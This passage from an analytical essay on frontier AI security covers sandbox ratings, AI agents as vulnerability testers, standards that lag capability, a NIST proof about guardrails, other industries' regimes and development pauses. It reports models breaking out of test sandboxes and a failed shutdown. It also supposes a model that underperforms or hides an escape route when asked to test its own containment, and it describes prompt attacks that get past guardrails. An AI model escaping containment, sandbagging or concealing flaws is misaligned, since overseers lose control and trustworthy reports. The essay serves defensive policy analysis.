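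Makers of safes solved a similar problem by having laboratories attack their products with specified tools for a set number of minutes. A rating for sandboxes could list which model attacked the environment, how long it had, how much computing power it used and what it reached. Larch could then compare two suppliers before giving either one an unreleased model. The rating would need an expiry date because a much better attacking model arrives every few months.

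Irregular is preparing a white paper on containment and how to run hacking tests safely. It may well be useful, since the firm now knows how such a test can go wrong. Developers should still want the eventual measure to come from someone who doesn't sell test environments.

### Models as testers

AI models now do much of the searching for vulnerabilities. In OpenAI's internal campaign, staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, and AI agents wrote all the fixes. Only 0.53% of the fixes later had to be undone.

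The agents also produced a lot of noise. OpenAI identified 37% of the findings as duplicates, and agents could reproduce only 19.5% of findings on a running system. Some of the others may have been real flaws in software that the agents couldn't set up properly. Among findings that went through this live check, the false-positive rate was 0.81%, low enough for engineers to take the remaining reports seriously.

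None of these figures shows what share of the existing flaws the agents found. A low false-positive rate means that most reported flaws are real, but how far a clean result can be trusted depends on how many flaws the agents miss. OpenAI could estimate the miss rate by planting known flaws in copies of its systems and counting how many the agents find. If they found 45 out of 50, that would suggest a miss rate of about 10% for flaws of that kind, but the test would not measure the miss rate for kinds that nobody thought to plant.

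An AI model is well suited to testing containment because it is the kind of attacker that the sandbox has to hold. It can try thousands of approaches, including odd ones that a human expert would dismiss. The US agencies therefore recommend attacks by both people and AI systems. Anthropic also asks its outside testers to have the model under test look for flaws in the environment before the test begins.

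Having the model search for ways out of its own containment gives the closest match in ability, but the model might not try its hardest, or might not report a way out that it could use later. Human testers and a different model can check its work. The search also needs a second layer of strong containment around it, since a model that succeeds has briefly escaped the first. Anthropic's rules therefore call for close human supervision during this stage.

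## Why standards lag behind capability

Testers and auditors can check whether a security measure works, but someone has to ask for the measure first. The complaint that standards come too late is partly right. The length of the delay depends on the threat, and on whether we measure it to when a standard is written, when developers adopt it, or when someone verifies that they comply.

### Dating the stages

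The two main threats to a frontier developer have very different timelines.

| Stage | Theft of weights by the strongest states | A model that breaks out of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat documented | October 2023 and May 2024: RAND's interim and full reports on protecting weights | May 2025: a researcher uses OpenAI's o3 to find an unknown flaw in Linux |
| Requirement written | March 2026: first, partial draft of the SL5 standard | 16 October 2026: ten voluntary practices from three US agencies |
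| Measures adopted | 2028 or 2029, if the SL5 Task Force meets its goal | From August 2026, in part, by organisations that had had incidents |
| Measures verified | No date | No published outside findings on the rebuilt environments so far |

The draft standard against theft came 22 months after RAND's full report and covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. If developers stay on schedule, they will reach SL5 four or five years after the report. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the draft mainly with automated AI research in mind, note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so the protection could arrive a year after the models that need it.

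For containment, the length of the lag depends on the starting date. NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices 87 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test sandboxes. Publishing them in 87 days was quick, but the agencies were reacting to an accident. Counting from the Linux demonstration, they took about 17 months.

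In this case, organisations adopted measures before the official text appeared. OpenAI was already requiring stronger isolation in August, and AISI had finished its first round of changes by 1 October. Both could act early because much of what they needed was ordinary practice. For more than a decade, NIST's catalogue had included an instruction to block unapproved traffic. Developers were therefore behind existing standards, which were themselves behind the models. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary for the think tank CSIS, also finds deep flaws in both developers' cybersecurity and AI regulation.

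### What the models gained in the meantime

At the start of 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Hacking skills rose faster. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the success rate in capture-the-flag exercises, where a hacker has to find text hidden in a protected system, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. NIST also published the concept paper for its AI overlays in August 2025, but it took until January 2026 to publish even the annotated outline.

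METR tracks AI progress by task length, the time people need for tasks that models can complete with about 50% reliability. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox puts the historical doubling time at about seven months and, on one interpretation of the data since 2024, at about three and a half. The British security code took 28 months to get from its first consultation to the deadline for endorsing it as a European Standard. In that time, task length would double four times at the slower rate (a 16-fold increase) or eight times at the faster rate (a 256-fold increase). A rule that depends on what models can do might need new wording each time task length doubles, though a rule against unapproved connections would not.

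METR's November estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, which suggests that progress is speeding up further. According to Bot Mutiny, the past year brought roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

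The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR gets a lower figure, 1.4, for all developers together and offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

An ISO standard usually takes about three years to write. If AI improves at twice the old rate, it will make six years' worth of progress at the old rate while the drafters work, or between 3.3 and 8.7 years' worth across METR's range. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Hacking has a clearer outcome than most work, because an attacker either gets in or doesn't, so the estimate may be more relevant to security than to many other fields.

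Few people forecast the pace of AI progress well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). A standards committee writing for models three years away will probably forecast no better.

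### Drafting by consensus

The usual explanation for the lag is that too many people have to agree on a standard. NIST's overlays still had no public draft 14 months after the concept paper, which fits this explanation. A voluntary standard has little force if large companies reject it, so its drafters have reason to keep consulting until the objections stop.

The 87 days do not fit this explanation well. Three agencies agreed on a text quickly because it was short and voluntary and nearly all of it built on existing controls. The British code does not fit well either. Its substance hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, so much of that time must have gone into approving the text at each new level.

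Government standards can also go out of date because the responsible agency doesn't update them, even when nobody is blocking a revision. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), the RAND study of compliance in other industries, cites an independent review of security rules for US chemical plants. The review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years, and that some plants no longer found it relevant.

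Consensus probably explains much of the delay for measures that are new or expensive, but it can't explain Larch's forgotten internet connection, since the experts had agreed on that control long ago.

### Buildings, chips and people

Some protections lag because they take years to build. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal by Nevo, who led RAND's report on model weights, argued that no existing facility could make full use of frontier AI systems and also defend them against a determined attack by the most capable states. Nevo also argued that the US would still be years away from such protection even if its national security suddenly depended on it. He put the cost of full-scale secure data centres in the tens of billions of dollars.

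Chips have similar lead times. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop. Suppose a chip takes four years from first design to delivery. To get protected chips in 2029, Larch would have had to request them in 2025, a year before the SL5 draft specified which protections they needed.

Long construction times explain the lag well for the SL5 target but poorly for the failures of 2026, because changing a network filter takes hours or weeks. They also do not explain why preparations began so late. A long construction time is a reason to start early, as Nevo proposes. The government would first fund small pilot facilities that run finished models but do not train new ones, and full-scale construction would follow once the designs had worked. Developers could then switch to the strongest protection when they needed it, without slowing their work beforehand.

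### Who knows what

A good standard needs both developers' knowledge of their own models and networks and intelligence agencies' knowledge of how foreign spies operate. Nevo wants key industry staff to get security clearances faster so that agencies can share classified warnings with them. Nevo also proposes that US intelligence and military agencies carry out quarterly attack exercises, using physical break-ins and previously unknown software flaws, because commercial testers can't imitate the most advanced state operations.

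Mitch and colleagues encountered this divide in their own interviews. Few of their 17 interviewees were current employees of AI developers, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part because a new administration was just taking office.

The capability that a standard should match is partly secret. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once it included the latest internal models. A committee that sees only released products therefore starts its work with outdated information.

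The SL5 draft is evidence that the two sides can work together. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former NSA cybersecurity director, though being listed does not imply endorsement of everything in the draft. After nine months of workshops and research, the draft still covered only part of what SL5 requires, so collaboration does not remove the other causes of delay. In June 2026, OpenAI's own monitoring reported suspicious activity and staff let the test continue, so missing intelligence was not the problem in that case.

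### The price of going first

According to Nevo, companies spend less on security than society would want because much of the harm from a theft falls on other people, and because a company that pays for strong security when its competitors don't falls behind them.

Suppose stronger protection would cost Larch $300 million a year and cut the annual risk of theft from 5% to 1%. A theft would cost Larch $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The protection would save Larch an average of $80 million a year (4% of $2 billion), for a net loss of $220 million. Society as a whole would save an average of $880 million a year (4% of $22 billion), nearly three times the cost. Even if Larch's managers care about the public, they may find it hard to justify the loss to investors.

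A shared standard helps with the second problem because, according to Mitch and colleagues, companies have less reason to hold back on security if they trust that their competitors have to meet the same requirements. Without that trust, they may see security as something that slows them down. Former employees of frontier developers have said that their companies were lax about security because they wanted to move fast.

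Competition also gives a developer reasons to protect itself. A thief who copies Larch's weights may sell them to its closest rival. Leading developers are rich, employ skilled security staff and have promised, in published policies, more protection for more capable models. They have also accepted delays while competing hard with each other. OpenAI paused training in August 2026, and Anthropic announced a six-week delay in December. However, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development for safety reasons. The pressure to keep going is evidently strong, although developers can sometimes resist it.

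### Rules that age badly

Some of the delay is deliberate, because governments that fear locking in the wrong measures wait for more evidence. Singer and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report* both describe this as one side of the evidence dilemma. The EU code's sandbox measure is a small example of the risk, since it was aimed at models that copy out their own weights and did not cover the failure that occurred a year later.

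One remedy is to require a result and leave the method open. The rules for chemical plants set 18 security objectives, such as deterring theft, and let each plant choose how to meet them. The payment card industry's standard is more detailed, but a company may use a different measure if it can show that the measure meets the same objective. A rule for Larch could forbid a model under test from reaching any system outside an approved list, which would still make sense however capable the models became.

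Flexible rules are harder to enforce than strict ones. Mitch and colleagues found that flexible rules give companies room to underinvest, so the regulator has to review each security plan, and two reviewers may disagree about what is enough. This extra work is a serious drawback because few qualified auditors are available for frontier AI. Strict rules are easier to check, but they can encourage companies to focus on meeting the listed requirements rather than on improving security.

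The dilemma is also less severe for cheap measures. If a rule makes Larch keep network logs that turn out to be useless, it has wasted some storage, whereas an unnecessary isolated data centre would waste billions. That favours requiring cheap measures early and waiting for more evidence before requiring expensive ones. But the expensive measures also take years to build, so waiting for evidence causes the longest delays there.

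### A threat that improves with the product

Better AI models can make attackers more capable, because attackers can use them too, whereas in most industries a better product gives attackers no such help. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools sooner than defenders, who often have to evaluate a tool, get approval and coordinate its use across critical systems. In a containment failure, the model itself breaches the sandbox, so a sandbox that held one generation of models may not contain the next.

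Defenders also benefit from more capable models. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If it is right, protection could improve along with capability, at least at companies that give defence enough computing power. Some controls also work regardless of the attacker's skill. Removing a network cable, for example, stops even a very capable model from sending data through it. The problem is worst for safeguards that must detect an attack, such as the filters that decide which requests a model will answer.

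### A proof about guardrails

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that, in its view, supports replacing fixed safeguards of this kind with continuous monitoring and updating. The author is Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the institute. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt, which is a message designed to get a model past its restrictions. The argument in Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Kurt Gödel's discovery of 1931 that no fixed set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. It runs roughly as follows:

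1. A developer's policy forbids certain prompts. There are infinitely many of them, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.
2. Choose a large number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
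3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for even one forbidden prompt. A simple search program could then go through all such prompts and all proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
4. The search program is short. Besides a fixed part, it needs only the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. If the fixed part has 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits. Yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

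The argument establishes a limit on what a checker can prove. That proof alone does not support NIST and Vassilev's conclusion that some prompt will always get past the guardrails. The truths the checker cannot prove concern the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without proving them. For example, a filter that refuses every message is useless, but it lets nothing forbidden through. A filter that accepts only ten approved commands also lets nothing forbidden through, provided all ten are harmless.

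A filter loose enough to be useful will probably always miss something, though experience supports this conclusion better than the theorem does. A useful chatbot has to accept ordinary language, and attackers can disguise a request as fiction, split it over a long conversation or draw the key word with typed symbols. Vassilev cites research in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

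The proof applies only to attacks through prompts, so it has no bearing on whether a thief can steal a storage drive or whether Larch has closed its forgotten connection. It also does not show how to find a prompt that works, so defenders can still make the search harder.

NIST recommends that testers constantly look for new attacks, that developers update the guardrails against whatever the testers find, and that organisations be ready to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. Defences must keep improving to achieve this, because better AI models make new attacks easier to find.

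Standards can accommodate this by requiring a process. For example, a standard might require Larch to attack its own filters every week, repair serious gaps within ten days and test the repairs. An auditor could check the dates, and the list of known attacks could grow without a new edition of the standard. But Larch could search lazily for gaps and still report an excellent record, so the auditor would also have to check how good the searchers are.

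### What other industries did

Mitch and colleagues compared US security regimes that already bind private companies. The regimes differ widely in what prompted them and how long they took to become effective.

| Industry | What prompted the rules | Main dates | Later problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The danger of a radioactive release | Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | None that the study dwells on |
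| Electricity | Blackouts, including one in 1965 that affected more than 30 million people | Voluntary standards after 1965; legal power to penalise companies in 2005 | Some companies did not fully follow the voluntary standards; a 2019 review found gaps in the mandatory ones |
| Chemicals | The danger of theft or sabotage; more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a site | Guidance in 2009, a new law in 2014 | Outdated cybersecurity guidance; the law's authority expired in 2023 |
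| Health care | The need to protect patient data as records became digital | HIPAA, the health privacy law, 1996 | Audits in 2016 and 2017 found widespread violations |

The electricity industry's history most resembles the path that frontier AI is on now. After its first major blackout, the industry adopted voluntary standards, but more accidents followed, including the largest blackout in the grid's history in 2003. The industry's standards group asked for legal powers because voluntary rules weren't enough, and it got them 40 years after the first blackout. Rules can also come early. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 before the United States had a commercial nuclear power plant.

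Verification took a long time even where the rules were binding. For years, the health department relied mainly on health care organisations to assess themselves, and when it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found missing protections such as multifactor authentication, and a final rule requiring many of them to undergo outside assessments did not appear until October 2024. These cases are among the best evidence that self-assessment is not enough, and they come from industries with much clearer rules than frontier AI has.

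Frontier AI differs from the electricity and nuclear industries in ways that limit the comparison. The harm from a blackout or a radioactive release was obvious, but there is little precedent for serious public harm caused by poor security at an AI developer, so legislators have to act on a forecast. The US government also developed the nuclear industry's technology itself and could set conditions before it let companies in. Frontier AI was developed by private companies, some of them outside the United States. AI capability can also increase substantially while inspectors are writing their report, unlike the power of a reactor.

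AI should be easier to regulate than health privacy in one respect, because there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, and at one point the department had only 60 investigators, or more than 16,000 organisations per investigator. A small team of inspectors could visit every frontier developer each year, provided that the government could hire people who understood what they were looking at.

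Mitch and colleagues do not present any of these regimes as a model to copy. Political compromise shaped many of their features, and there is too little public data on companies' actual security to tell which regime protects best.

### Faster standards or slower development

Standards bodies can close part of the gap by working faster. They could issue short voluntary guidance within weeks of a new threat, as the US agencies nearly did in October, and follow it with a formal standard that has a fixed date for revision. This helps most where developers are willing to act but don't know what to do. It helps much less with SL5, because Larch would still need years to get the buildings and chips even if the complete standard appeared tomorrow.

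The alternative is to slow model development until the protection is ready. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the clearest example so far. After the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each type of work and let it resume once it was safe enough, giving safety and alignment research priority for the new environments. On 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that its upcoming model Astra had Critical hacking ability, it also paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter controls. Much of that work was still paused in mid-August.

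OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, a sixth of the time the US agencies needed for their guidance and a tiny fraction of the time it takes to build a secure data centre. A fixed-length pause is useful only if the missing protection can be put in place before it ends. The rule for Astra is better designed because it has no end date. Each piece of work can proceed only once its safeguards exist, so capability can't advance before they do.

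OpenAI reports that pausing was very expensive and delayed its research, and a developer that pauses also loses time to competitors that don't. Anthropic used this concern about competitors to justify dropping its promise to stop unilaterally. A pause that applied to all leading developers would solve this problem, but governments would have to agree on it across borders and find a way to verify compliance.

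Someone also has to decide when the safeguards are good enough, and in August OpenAI made that decision itself. The training run with the filtering gap and the failed shutdown followed a month later. An outside check beforehand might have found either fault. It would have lengthened the pause, but probably only by days or weeks.

Slower development is therefore a realistic answer to containment failures, where the missing measures are mostly familiar and quick to install. But developers that waited for protection against the strongest states would have to stop until 2028 or 2029, while the delays OpenAI and Anthropic have announced so far are mostly weeks long. Starting construction early, as Nevo proposes, would shorten that wait, but someone would have to pay for the buildings before knowing whether they were needed.
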